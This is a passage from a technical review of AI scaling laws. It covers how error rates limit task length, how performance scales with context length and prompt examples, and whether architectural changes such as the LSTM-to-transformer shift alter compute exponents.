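The constant-error model assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every task, but an AI's failures cluster on the tasks that are hard for it. Suppose its error rate per step is 2% on half the tasks and 0.2% on the other half. It then completes 90-step tasks half the time and 800-step tasks 10% of the time. If it instead had the average error rate of 1.1% on every task, those lengths would be only 63 and 208 steps. Success therefore falls more slowly with length than the constant-error model predicts, and the 50% horizon is a poor guide to the horizon at other success rates.

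Models can also notice and repair their mistakes. If a model repairs a share r of them, and the repairs cause no new mistakes, the length it can complete becomes

n ≈ ln(1/q) / (ε(1 − r))

If ε is 1% and the model repairs 90% of its mistakes, it can complete a task of about 690 steps half the time. If it repairs 95%, that length doubles to about 1,380 steps, even though the model makes mistakes just as often. Better self-correction could be one reason that time horizons grow faster with compute than we would expect from the loss, but Sinha and colleagues' experiments can't test this because they count any mistake as a failure.

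In those experiments, the error rate also rose as the task went on. Even the best model in the running-total experiment, Qwen3-32B, had failed more than half the time by turn 15. That corresponds to an average error of at least 4.5% per turn, for a model that was almost perfect on the first. (The first turn is a little easier, because the total starts at zero and there is nothing to add.)

The growing length of the conversation or the model's own earlier mistakes could cause this decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the previous answers was wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy on turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone lowered it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because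 language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more.

Length had almost no effect on models with over 200 billion parameters, at least up to 100 turns, but these models still showed self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of AI agents, including shopping on a website.

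If the error rate rises with length, improvements are worth less. Suppose the error on step i is c·i, so that it increases in proportion to the number of steps taken. The errors over n steps then add up to about c·n²/2, and setting this equal to ln(1/q) gives

n ≈ √(2·ln(1/q)/c)

Halving c now makes the task only 41% longer instead of twice as long, so the exponent for compute also halves. Self-conditioning, where a mistake left in the conversation makes further ones more likely, matters on tasks where the model could otherwise recover. It can't shorten the run before the first mistake, because there are no errors to copy yet.

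These departures from the simple model have opposing effects, so the simple model can't predict the exponent for task length from the exponent for loss. But it does explain why a small gain in accuracy can make a large difference to the tasks an AI system can finish.

### The cost of training on longer tasks

Long tasks are also harder to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. When rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them, it is harder to work out which actions to reinforce.

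Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, studied this with a task simple enough to control. A network labelled images of handwritten digits and got an immediate reward for each right answer. They then made the training algorithm give each answer credit for later rewards as well, over a horizon of h steps, with h between 1 and 256. The later rewards had nothing to do with the answer, so a longer horizon only added noise. (This horizon is the delay over which the algorithm assigns credit, which is different from METR's time horizon.)

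The theory predicts that one part of the noise doesn't depend on the horizon length h and another grows roughly in proportion to it. Averaging over more examples cancels the noise, so the number of examples needed to reach a given level of performance should be about a + b·h. The experimental results fit this line closely, except at short horizons and for larger models.

Once the horizon h is large, doubling it doubles the compute needed. On a log-log plot of the best model size against compute, a longer horizon moves the line to the right without changing its slope, so it changes the coefficient but not the exponent. The measured lines, however, became somewhat flatter at longer horizons, which Hilton and colleagues attribute to the larger models not having trained for long enough.

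The coefficient can vary even when the exponent barely changes. The exponents for the digit task with a horizon of one step and for the video game Dota 2 were similar, but a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2. If the same holds for language models, training on week-long tasks will take far more compute than training on hour-long ones, but each doubling of compute should still bring the same proportional benefit.

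That condition may well not hold. In the digit task, no action affects what happens next, and the network never has to discover a long sequence of actions that works. Hilton and colleagues also warn against relying on the exact exponents. More recently, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that average reward doesn't extrapolate reliably to larger training runs, although a rating similar to the Elo system in chess does. The paper argues that no scaling laws hold for arbitrary reinforcement learning tasks.

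## How performance changes with context length

Long tasks usually involve long inputs, such as a whole codebase or a record of everything the model has done so far. The context window used in training limits what a model can learn to use, and the prompt length determines how much text it has for a given task. A model trained on a short window can therefore fail to benefit from a long prompt, and training on a longer window may not help if the prompts are short.

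### Why each further token of context helps less

Most of the information about the next word is in the few words just before it. Earlier text can still help, but by less and less. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues measured how quickly this benefit shrinks in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*. They use the conditional entropy H_n, which is the loss a perfect predictor would have if it could see only the previous n tokens. They assume that it approaches its floor as a power law:

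H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

They estimated γ as 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0.265 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Doubling the context therefore removes 20% of the loss above the floor on TinyStories and 17% on WikiText, and halving that loss takes about 8 and 14 times as much context, respectively. The benefit of the nth token back falls faster, as n^(−γ−1). On TinyStories, the 100th token back reduces the loss about one twentieth as much as the 10th.

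H_n can't be measured by counting, because almost every long sequence of words occurs only once, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained models. A model's average loss after seeing n tokens can't be lower than H_n, and it gets closer to H_n as the training data grows. Several kinds of model, including one that isn't a transformer, gave similar curves, so γ seems to be a property of the text.

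### From correlations to a data exponent

A model with little training data can't use all of its context. To learn that a token n places back matters, it needs enough examples for the relationship to stand out from chance. Cagnetta and colleagues turn this into a prediction of the data exponent in four steps:

1. Count how often each pair of tokens occurs n places apart, and subtract how often that would happen by chance. The strongest pattern in the resulting table weakens with distance as n^(−β). (This β describes the text and is not the β of the Chinchilla formula.)
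2. With D training tokens, random error in these counts is proportional to D^(−1/2).
3. The pattern is detectable only where it is stronger than the random error. That is true out to a distance n*, the prediction horizon, which grows as D^(1/(2β)).
4. If the model uses everything within the horizon well and nothing beyond it, its loss is about H_n at n = n*. Substituting the horizon into the formula for H_n gives

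L − H_∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The fourth step assumes that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within its horizon well. If the loss from using them badly falls as D^(−δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). On TinyStories, δ was larger than γ/(2β) at every distance the researchers checked, up to 12 tokens. They expect δ to be below γ/(2β) for shallow networks, which would give those networks smaller overall exponents.

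The table shows what the theory predicts for the two collections.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Growth of the horizon with 10× the data | 3.7× | 3.4× |
| Cut in loss above the floor with 10× the data | 35% | 28% |

The researchers tested these predictions by training small transformers from scratch on increasingly large samples of each collection. The loss fell at close to the predicted rate. The range of exponents they estimated from the training runs overlapped the predicted range for up to 10 of the first 12 data points on TinyStories and all 8 on WikiText.

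They also plotted a separate learning curve for each number n of preceding tokens. The theory predicts that these curves will coincide if one multiplies the loss by n^γ and divides the amount of data by n^(2β), and they very nearly did. This is better evidence for the theory than the overall slope, because many theories could predict one slope correctly. But for Llama-style models on TinyStories, the curves lined up better with a β of 0.6 to 0.7 than with the measured 0.88.

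The prediction depends partly on trained models, because γ comes from their losses. The rescaling works only if the floor H_∞ is small enough to ignore. Leaving out the floor lowers a fitted exponent, which is probably part of why the predicted exponents are lower than the 0.28 to 0.37 from fits of the Chinchilla formula.

The experiments also fall far short of the context lengths of current models. The prediction horizon reached only a few tens of tokens, and on WikiText the correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens. Even if the short-range law continued, 100,000 times as much data would extend the horizon about 460-fold, to something like 10,000 tokens. Models that can find a fact hundreds of thousands of tokens back must therefore be using something other than average correlations between pairs of words. They may be using a general skill of looking up a name or number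 that appeared earlier, which a model can learn from short texts and then apply at greater distances.

### How long the training window should be

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) found in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* that a longer training window helps only up to a point. They trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of long books, using windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Every run used the same data and number of training steps. They then tested the models on short inputs.

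Scores on two sets of question-answering and language-understanding tests peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and then declined. Next-token prediction on ordinary text peaked at about 8,192. The pattern was the same for all four model sizes. The best window was longer for tests with longer items:

| Test | Mean item length (tokens) | Best training window | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (news text) | 28 | 512 | 18 |
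| Multiple-choice questions | 65 | 2,048 | 32 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 88 | 2,048 | 23 |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 135 | 2,048 | 15 |
| WikiSPAN (Wikipedia articles) | 504 | 8,192 | 16 |

Performance stopped improving, or began to fall, once the window was about 15 to 32 times the mean length of the test items. This rule is approximate, because it is based on five tests and each window was double the one before. For items averaging 100,000 tokens, the same ratio would put the best window between 1.5 and 3.2 million tokens, so the rule doesn't imply that million-token windows are too long for tasks that need them. However, nobody has tested the rule at anything like that length.

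Uzunoglu and colleagues think long windows do harm because the model can reduce its loss by copying facts from the text, so it learns less about storing them in its parameters. When a later prompt omits a fact, the model then has no stored version to use. To test whether length alone was responsible, they filled long windows with unrelated 512-token chunks from different books. Loss stayed about the same at every window length, so both the early gains and the later decline seem to require useful distant text.

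They tested the explanation more directly by fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each accompanied by eight short documents. When tested without documents, models trained with all eight documents on the question's subject scored 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points lower than models trained with documents on another subject. They also depended much more on the documents, with the gap between their accuracy with helpful documents and with misleading ones growing by 18 to 43 points.

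The fine-tuning result is good evidence that models can come to rely on supplied text. The decline in pretraining could also be caused by too little training on short contexts. In a window of 32,768 tokens, only about 1.5% of positions have 500 or fewer tokens before them. At the best windows in the table, between 3% and 7% of positions had a context no longer than the average test item. The experiment with unrelated chunks doesn't rule this out, because every position in those windows had at most 512 tokens of relevant context, so those models were trained on plenty of short contexts.

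Developers mostly avoid the problem by training on short sequences first and extending the window later, but some of it may remain. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared short-window and long-window versions of two openly released model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, on standard short tests. The long-window versions were significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons, even though they had received more training.

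### Continued training on long sequences

In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how much long-sequence training should follow the short-sequence stage. They trained models on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and then on sequences of about 32,000, varying the amount of each. To measure how well the models used distant text, they looked only at tokens that a reference model predicted well from the full document but much less well from only the nearest 4,096 tokens. Just 1.4% of the tokens in their test documents met this condition, so an average over all tokens would have hidden most of the effect.

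The average loss on those tokens followed an extended version of the Chinchilla formula:

L = A/N^α + B₁/D₁^β₁ + B₂/D₂^β₂ + C

N is the number of non-embedding parameters, D₁ is the number of tokens from short sequences, and D₂ is the number from long ones. Constants fitted to models with 31 to 245 million parameters predicted the losses of an 821-million-parameter model with an average error below 2%. The average error was 0.7% in a longer run, where the larger model trained on about 100 billion long-sequence tokens, more than eight times as many as any model used in the fit.

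Treating short-sequence and long-sequence tokens as interchangeable made the predictions worse, so training on one doesn't simply substitute for training on the other. Letting the terms interact, as Videau and colleagues do for ordinary pretraining loss, didn't consistently improve the predictions either.

The constant C is less trustworthy than the predictions. It came out between −0.6 and −0.8, although this kind of loss can't be negative. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the formula would predict perfect accuracy on these tokens after between 11 and 30 trillion tokens of each kind. The formula is therefore useful for forecasting over a limited range, but not for estimating the lowest possible loss.

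The gains also appeared on RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks that mostly require finding specific information in a long text. At a prompt length of about 32,000 tokens, the larger model's score rose with no clear sign of levelling off by 100 billion training tokens. Most of the improvement came from retrieval tasks of medium difficulty. Models with more of this training also generally did better after Qiao and colleagues extended their context windows to 128,000 tokens, and after they fine-tuned the models for long documents or for searching and using tools.

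This is consistent with the harm Uzunoglu and colleagues found, because they trained their models at a single window length from the start and then gave them short inputs, while Qiao and colleagues trained on short sequences first and tested on long inputs. The RULER scores come from one model of modest size, and they don't show whether the extra compute would have been better used on a larger model.

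### A law for prompt length

Once training is over, the window is fixed and only the prompt changes. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, modelled a test score P as the product of three terms:

P = [1 − exp(−A(C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B(n/n₀)^β)] × σ(w − n)

C is training compute, n is the prompt length and w is the training window. The first term rises with compute and levels off at 1, and the second does the same with prompt length. The third is a penalty, close to 1 when the prompt fits in the window and close to 0 when it doesn't. (The paper prints the difference inside σ the other way round, but the accompanying text describes the behaviour given here.)

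The terms multiply because a model needs both useful text in its context and the ability to use that text, so increasing one adds little when the other is low.

The fit used 12 versions of Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters and context windows from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The prompts contained up to 511 solved examples followed by a new problem. The fit's average error was 1.0 percentage point for arithmetic, 3.7 for common-sense questions and 0.7 for translation into English.

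| Task | A | C₀ (FLOP) | Compute exponent α | Prompt exponent β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 9.96 | 9.7 × 10^29 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Common sense | 99.39 | 1.5 × 10^28 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| Translation | 5.55 | 5.4 × 10^29 | 0.23 | 2.97 |

For arithmetic, the 7-billion-parameter model's training compute of 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP gives

1 − exp(−9.96 × (7.8 × 10^22 / 9.7 × 10^29)^0.26) ≈ 0.133

Even with as many examples as it could use, this model would score only about 13%. The 13-billion-parameter model, with twice the compute, would score about 16%, and a model with ten times the compute would score about 23%.

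The prompt exponent determines how gradually the examples help as the prompt gets longer. The next table shows the second term's value at different prompt lengths, with each length given relative to the length at which the term reaches 50%.

| Prompt length | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% length | 17% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The 50% length | 50% | 50% | 50% |
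| Twice that | 64% | 78% | 99.6% |
| Ten times that | 92% | over 99.9% | 100% |

In translation, a few examples are enough to show the model what to do, and further ones add almost nothing. Arithmetic scores keep improving as many more examples are added. At the 50% length, the smaller model would score 0.133 × 0.50, or 6.6%, on arithmetic. Doubling the prompt would raise this to 8.5%, as long as the prompt still fit in the context window. With ten times the training compute, the same doubling would add 3.2 points instead of 1.9, because the compute and context terms are multiplied together.

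The part of the law that concerns prompt length has reasonable support. When Montgomery and colleagues fitted the law without prompts of over 10,000 tokens, it still predicted results on those prompts with average errors of 1.7, 6.7 and 0.6 points. The compute exponents have much weaker support. A and C₀ affect the result only in combination, so the compute term effectively has two adjustable constants. The models in the fit had essentially two levels of compute, and almost any rising curve with two constants could match the results at both.

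Tests on five other models gave mixed results. The law's predictions were accurate to about three points for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, but they underestimated Gemma 2 2B's common-sense score by 26 points. The paper describes these tests as covering three orders of magnitude in compute, but the values it lists differ by a factor of only about 80.

The sharp penalty at the edge of the window is also too simple. On RULER, the larger Llama 2 models did badly well before their prompts exceeded the window:

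| Prompt length | Accuracy when the window is the same length | Accuracy when the window is twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 63% | 68% |
| 16,000 | 39% | 62% |
| 32,000 | 38% | 51% |
| 64,000 | 28% | 45% |

A model with an advertised window of 64,000 tokens got little more than a quarter of the answers right when the prompt filled it. These models had very little training on long sequences (at most 0.2% of their total compute), so the decline is probably much steeper than in models with extensive long-sequence training. Even so, a model's advertised window is a poor guide to how much text it can use.

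### Finding one fact and combining many

The easiest use of a long prompt is retrieval, where the model has to find an answer that appears somewhere in the text. Other tasks, such as working out how often a contract changed or tracing a bug through several files, require the model to combine evidence from many places.

When a question requires many facts from a document, errors compound as they do over the steps of a long task, even if combining the facts is easy. If misses are independent, a model that finds each fact with 95% probability answers only 36% of questions that need twenty facts, while one that finds each with 99% probability answers 82%. When scores on a retrieval test are already near the maximum, a small increase can therefore correspond to a large improvement in what a model can do with a long document.

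Strong models can combine a lot of scattered information. GPT-5 did so in the running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues, presumably helped by the reasoning it can write out before answering. But that task specifies exactly which items to look up, whereas for most real questions the model has to work out which parts of the text matter.

The recent results of Qiao and colleagues are clearest for retrieval. After fine-tuning, they also tested their models on GraphWalks, which requires following links through a graph, and BABILong, which hides the facts needed for a reasoning problem in a long text. They reported the average score across these and two other benchmarks. This average generally rose with the amount of long-sequence training, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from combining evidence.

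An AI system can fail on a long document even when the model reads well. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) distinguishes four ways for information to go missing. The system may have no access to it, a summary may distort it, the software that builds the prompt may leave it out, or the model may receive it and fail to use it. Benchmarks that put all the evidence in the prompt test only whether the model uses what it receives. Giving an AI agent a longer context window means that less has to be left out of the prompt, but it doesn't provide information that the system never had.

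### The cost of attention

Longer contexts also cost more per token. In the attention step of a standard transformer, every token draws information from every token before it. In a layer of width m, comparing one token with an earlier one takes about 2m operations, and adding in the earlier token's information takes another 2m. In a text of n tokens, the average token has n/2 others before it, so attention costs about 2mn operations per token. The layer has about 12m² parameters, which cost 24m² operations per token. The ratio is

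attention cost / parameter cost ≈ n/(12m)

For a model with a width of 4,096, attention adds about 8% to the cost at 4,096 tokens. It costs as much as everything else at about 49,000 tokens and 20 times as much at a million. Beyond the crossover, doubling the length of a text nearly quadruples the cost of processing it. (Many newer models reduce the cost by skipping most of the comparisons.)

The training times that Uzunoglu and colleagues recorded roughly match this. For their two largest models, the formula predicts that lengthening the window from 512 to 32,768 tokens multiplies compute by 3.5 and 2.7, while measured GPU time rose by factors of 3.0 and 3.3. They used the same number of training tokens for every window length, so long windows would have looked even worse in a comparison at equal compute.

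If the loss above the floor falls as n^(−γ) and attention makes the compute for a long prompt grow as n², that loss falls as compute to the power −γ/2. The value of γ/2 would be 0.16 for TinyStories and 0.13 for WikiText, close to the 1/6 that Liu and Gore propose for pretraining compute. This comparison is speculative, because the γ values come from much shorter distances. Pretraining and long prompts also differ in an important practical way, because a developer pays for pretraining once, but someone has to pay for a long prompt each time a model processes it.

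### What visual tokens add

Images are another way to measure the value of a longer input, because a higher-resolution image contains more visual tokens. Zhao and colleagues fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula to two families of image models. In their version, α is the exponent for the size of the language model, N, and β is the exponent for the number of visual tokens, R.

For the QwenVL models, the median β was 0.17, so using ten times as many visual tokens removed about a third of the error that comes from too little visual detail. The median α for these models was 0.59, so error fell faster with model size than with visual tokens.

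The InternVL models' median β of 4.66 is almost certainly a product of how InternVL processes images, rather than evidence that extra visual tokens are enormously valuable. InternVL divides each image into at most twelve tiles and chooses the number of tiles mainly by the image's shape. Making images about nine times as wide as the smallest size left the number of tiles unchanged for 70% of questions. The number of visual tokens typically varied by only 22%, too little to estimate an exponent. In 9 of the 12 InternVL fits, β rose to the highest value the fitting program allowed. QwenVL's token counts varied by a factor of at least 34 over the same range of image sizes, so its exponent is much more reliable.

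The QwenVL exponents also show how to divide a fixed budget. Zhao and colleagues found that the cost of processing an image and a question grew about as N × R^0.77. At the lowest error for a given cost,

N ∝ C^(β/(β + 0.77α)) and R ∝ C^(α/(β + 0.77α))

With the median QwenVL exponents, ten times the compute calls for a model about 1.9 times as large and nearly nine times as many visual tokens. Visual tokens get most of the increase even though their exponent is smaller, because error from having too few of them falls slowly and their number has to grow a lot to keep pace with the gains from a larger model. In the Chinchilla formula, too, the input with the smaller exponent has to grow more. The compute estimate leaves out attention between tokens and the part of the model that first processes the image, so it probably understates the compute needed at very high resolutions.

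As with text, models need more than access to the evidence to answer correctly. Reasoning questions had higher error floors than perception questions, and their average accuracy was below 20% more often (in 42% of cases, compared with 27%).

### Can context replace model size?

Context can replace some of the information a model would otherwise have to store. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that a model with a longer context never needs to store more information about a task to reach the same accuracy, because it can always ignore the extra text and do what a model with a shorter context would do. It may also need to store less.

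Supplying information through context works best when the model lacks a fact. Qiu cites experiments by Shao and colleagues in which models could search a large collection of documents. Performance rose steadily as the collection grew, and in some cases a smaller model with the collection beat a larger model without it, even though both had used the same training compute. The comparison leaves out the cost of storing and searching the documents, which a user pays for as long as the system runs. Information that didn't exist when the model was trained, such as the current state of a codebase, can only be supplied through context, however large the model is.

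The case that longer prompts can make up for a smaller model is weaker for skills. Under Montgomery and colleagues' law, the smaller Llama 2 model can match the larger one on arithmetic if the larger one has few examples. When the larger model has enough examples to reach 50% of its own maximum, the smaller one needs a prompt about 1.5 times as long to match it. Once the larger model has enough to reach 85%, the smaller one can't catch up with any number of examples. Against a model with ten times the compute, that threshold would be 58%. Zhao and colleagues' law for images adds its terms instead of multiplying them, but it has a similar limit, because more visual tokens can't reduce the error due to model size.

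Even among simple skills, some are easier to pick up from context than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained very small models on four artificial tasks, varying the number of solved examples in each prompt. As the number of examples grew, the models relied on them more for operations on binary strings and letter strings. Their reliance didn't change on arithmetic modulo 10, and on a simple cipher it changed only at the longest prompts. The researchers suggest that a model relies on context when doing so is easier to learn than the rule itself.

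Qiu expects that as models improve, careful selection and arrangement of the prompt will matter less, because stronger models can sort through the material themselves, but that access to current or private information will keep its value. To test this, researchers would have to vary the supplied information while holding the model and the compute per answer fixed, then repeat the experiment with larger models. Most published comparisons change more than one of these at once. For example, Qiu reports that one trained search system outperformed systems that already used retrieval by 20 to 41% on factual questions, but its developers had changed the model's training and its searches as well as the text it received.

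## Whether architecture changes the exponent

A network's architecture is the kinds of layers it contains and how they connect. A new architecture might change the exponent or only the coefficient.

### The compute-multiplier test

To tell the two apart, researchers can measure the compute multiplier at several scales. Suppose the old architecture's loss above the floor is A·C^(−γA) and the new one's is B·C^(−γB), where C is training compute. If the old architecture needs compute C to reach a certain loss and the new one needs only C/M, then

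A·C^(−γA) = B·(C/M)^(−γB)

Solving for the multiplier M gives

M = (A/B)^(1/γB) · C^(1 − γA/γB)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is larger, the multiplier grows with compute.

Doubling the exponent would make M grow as the square root of compute, but the reported differences in exponent between transformer designs are far smaller. A 5% increase in the exponent would make M grow by only about 12% for each tenfold increase in compute. Detecting such a small change takes very accurate measurements or a wide range of scales.

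The test also assumes that both architectures have the same floor. A lower floor would make M rise even if the exponents were equal, because a fixed advantage in loss becomes a larger share of the remaining loss as that loss shrinks.

### Evidence that only the coefficient changes

Most researchers have assumed that architecture affects only the coefficient, partly because Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's shape hardly matters. For example, a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But with their compute exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss by 3% takes about 1.8 times the compute. Comparing shapes at one model size also can't show whether the exponent differs.

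Wang cites more direct evidence. Bansal and colleagues found in 2022 that the data exponents of translation models stayed stable under several changes to the models and data. Volkova and colleagues compared optimizers, the algorithms that turn a model's errors into parameter updates, in 2026. Their forecasts were more stable when they gave every optimizer the same exponents and fitted only a rescaling of its resources. That could also mean their data were too noisy to pin down separate exponents. These results agree with Liu and Gore's argument that general features of transformers fix the exponents.

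In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether improvements to the transformer since 2017 had changed its compute exponent. They trained small transformers with either current or older choices of activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern version and 0.089 for the older one, which they treat as practically the same. Changing the optimizer from SGD, an older and simpler method, to Adam also made little difference to the exponent.

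Whether the optimizer Muon gives a constant gain can depend on how the models grow. Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole, whereas AdamW, the usual choice, scales the update to each parameter separately. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, by Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, cites two studies in which Muon was about 40% more compute-efficient than AdamW at every scale tested, as long as the researchers adjusted its settings properly for model size. In their own experiments, Chen and colleagues also found a constant gain when they made models only wider. When they increased width and depth together, Muon's advantage shrank with scale, which by the multiplier test means it has a slightly smaller exponent than Adam.

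### From LSTMs to transformers

The best evidence that architecture changes the exponent comes from comparing transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design for language models. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, while a transformer can use every earlier token directly. According to Chen and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that transformers have a larger model-size exponent because they make better use of long contexts. In 2021, Droppo and Elibol found steeper scaling for transformers in speech models.

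Gundlach and colleagues measured a compute exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. At those values, halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times the compute for an LSTM and 1,700 times for a transformer. The transformer's advantage grew within the range they measured. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

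Earlier estimates treated the transformer's advantage as a single number. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put it at a factor of about 7, which on a logarithmic scale is roughly a fifth of all the gains from better algorithms over nine years, though Gundlach and colleagues quote a figure of 60 from the same work. If the exponents differ, no single number can be right, because the advantage depends on the amount of compute used.

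This could explain why small experiments show much smaller gains from better algorithms than an earlier estimate, which was that they made language models 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes from the LSTM to the modern transformer in small experiments and found that together they reduced compute by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

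They then extended their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of a notable model in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360-fold. Replacing LSTMs with early transformers contributed a factor of 352, switching from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's split between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. On this account, most of the algorithmic progress came from two changes whose benefits grew with compute.

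The total is very uncertain because it extrapolates almost five orders of magnitude beyond the largest transformers in these experiments, which had 29 million parameters and used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP.

The comparison may not have been entirely fair to LSTMs either. The training sequences had 128 tokens, but the LSTM's error signal reached back only 32 tokens at a time. Gundlach and colleagues also say that LSTMs might scale better with more tuning. On the other hand, transformers make better use of long contexts, and such short sequences gave them little chance to benefit from this. There is fairly good evidence that transformers have a larger exponent, but not for the factor of 352.

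A difference in exponents also makes the rate of algorithmic progress depend on the baseline architecture. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use one modern design. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, only because developers keep using more compute, but their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers doesn't grow.

### Comparing many designs

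Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures in over 100 training runs, with models from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They measured loss after pretraining and accuracy after further training on language-understanding tasks. For each architecture, they fitted a straight line to each measure against compute. The table gives some of the slopes.

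| Architecture | Main difference from a plain transformer | Slope for pretraining loss | Slope for task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | none | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Universal Transformer | repeats layers with shared weights | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| MoS-Transformer | combines several output distributions | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| MLP-Mixer | replaces attention in the part that reads the input | 0.32 | −0.03 |
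| Performer | uses a cheaper approximation of attention | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Switch Transformer | uses a mixture of experts | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| ALBERT | shares one set of weights across all layers | 0.08 | −0.12 |

The plain transformer had the steepest slope on both measures, although other designs did better at some scales. The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, did well against the plain transformer on the language tasks at small sizes but not at larger ones.

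These slopes are roughly the drop in loss for each tenfold increase in compute (0.54 for the plain transformer), not power-law exponents, and they depend on a model's starting loss. MoS-Transformer's slope was smaller than the plain transformer's partly because its loss was already lower at all five sizes, which left less to remove. The study also trained every model for the same number of steps, so the models weren't compute-optimal. It is good evidence that some designs scale badly, particularly Performer and ALBERT, but it can't show whether the better designs differ in exponent or only in coefficient.

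The low slope for Switch Transformer is particularly doubtful. Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled its largest version poorly. The losses they list for the other four sizes fall by about 0.5 for each tenfold increase in compute, close to the plain transformer's slope.

Researchers have not settled whether mixture-of-experts models have a larger exponent. These models divide a layer into many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, so they can have far more parameters without using more compute per token. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study, also led by Krajewski, in which the advantage over dense transformers grew with compute. Gundlach and colleagues instead assume that the advantage is a constant factor of 2, based on other published estimates.

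*SMELT* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, fits a loss formula to mixture-of-experts models in which 85 to 97% of the parameters are inactive for any one token. The formula assumes that a larger inactive share lowers the coefficient and leaves the exponents unchanged. Including dense models, which have no inactive share, made the fit worse. The formula therefore can't show whether moving from a dense model to a mixture of experts changes the exponent.

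Outside natural language, a design that matches the structure of the problem can change the exponent. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An equivariant network has this symmetry built in, so it doesn't have to learn it from examples. Wang reports that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found different exponents for model size, data and compute when they built such symmetries into networks that predict atomic forces. In another study that Wang cites, convolutional networks scaled faster than transformers on artificial languages whose hierarchical structure suited them. These results show that larger exponents are possible, but natural language has no equally exact rule that a designer could build in, so they don't show how to get a larger exponent for language models.

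### Growing a model during training

Chen and colleagues tried to improve the exponent by making better use of depth. They divided a transformer into three parts with about the same number of layers: a prelude that processes the input, a core that does the intermediate computation, and a coda that produces the output.

Their first change was a boundary operator, a small step before each pass through the core and before the coda:

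new state = normalised state + α × prelude output

In a standard transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total. The total grows, so later layers change it proportionally less. The boundary operator rescales the total to a standard size, which gives later layers more influence. It also adds the prelude's output back in to reintroduce information about the input.

Another change was to run the core more than once. A looped model uses the same weights on every pass, while an untied model has separate weights for each pass, which makes it a deeper transformer.

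They also tried model growth, in which the model becomes deeper during training. The idea is that networks learn simple patterns first, so training at full depth from the start wastes compute. Training starts with two passes through the core and switches to four after between half and four fifths of the training tokens. A looped model repeats its core more often, while in an untied model they copy the trained cores and then train the copies separately.

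They trained models of eight kinds on web text, using about 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. The comparisons below each isolate one change.

| Change | Models compared | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOP | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary operator | one pass | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator | two passes, separate weights | about 1.10 | about 1.24 |
| Growth | four passes by the end instead of two | 1.09 | 1.16 |
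| Separate weights | two passes | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Separate weights | growing models | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Extra depth alone | standard transformers | 1.08 | 1.08 |

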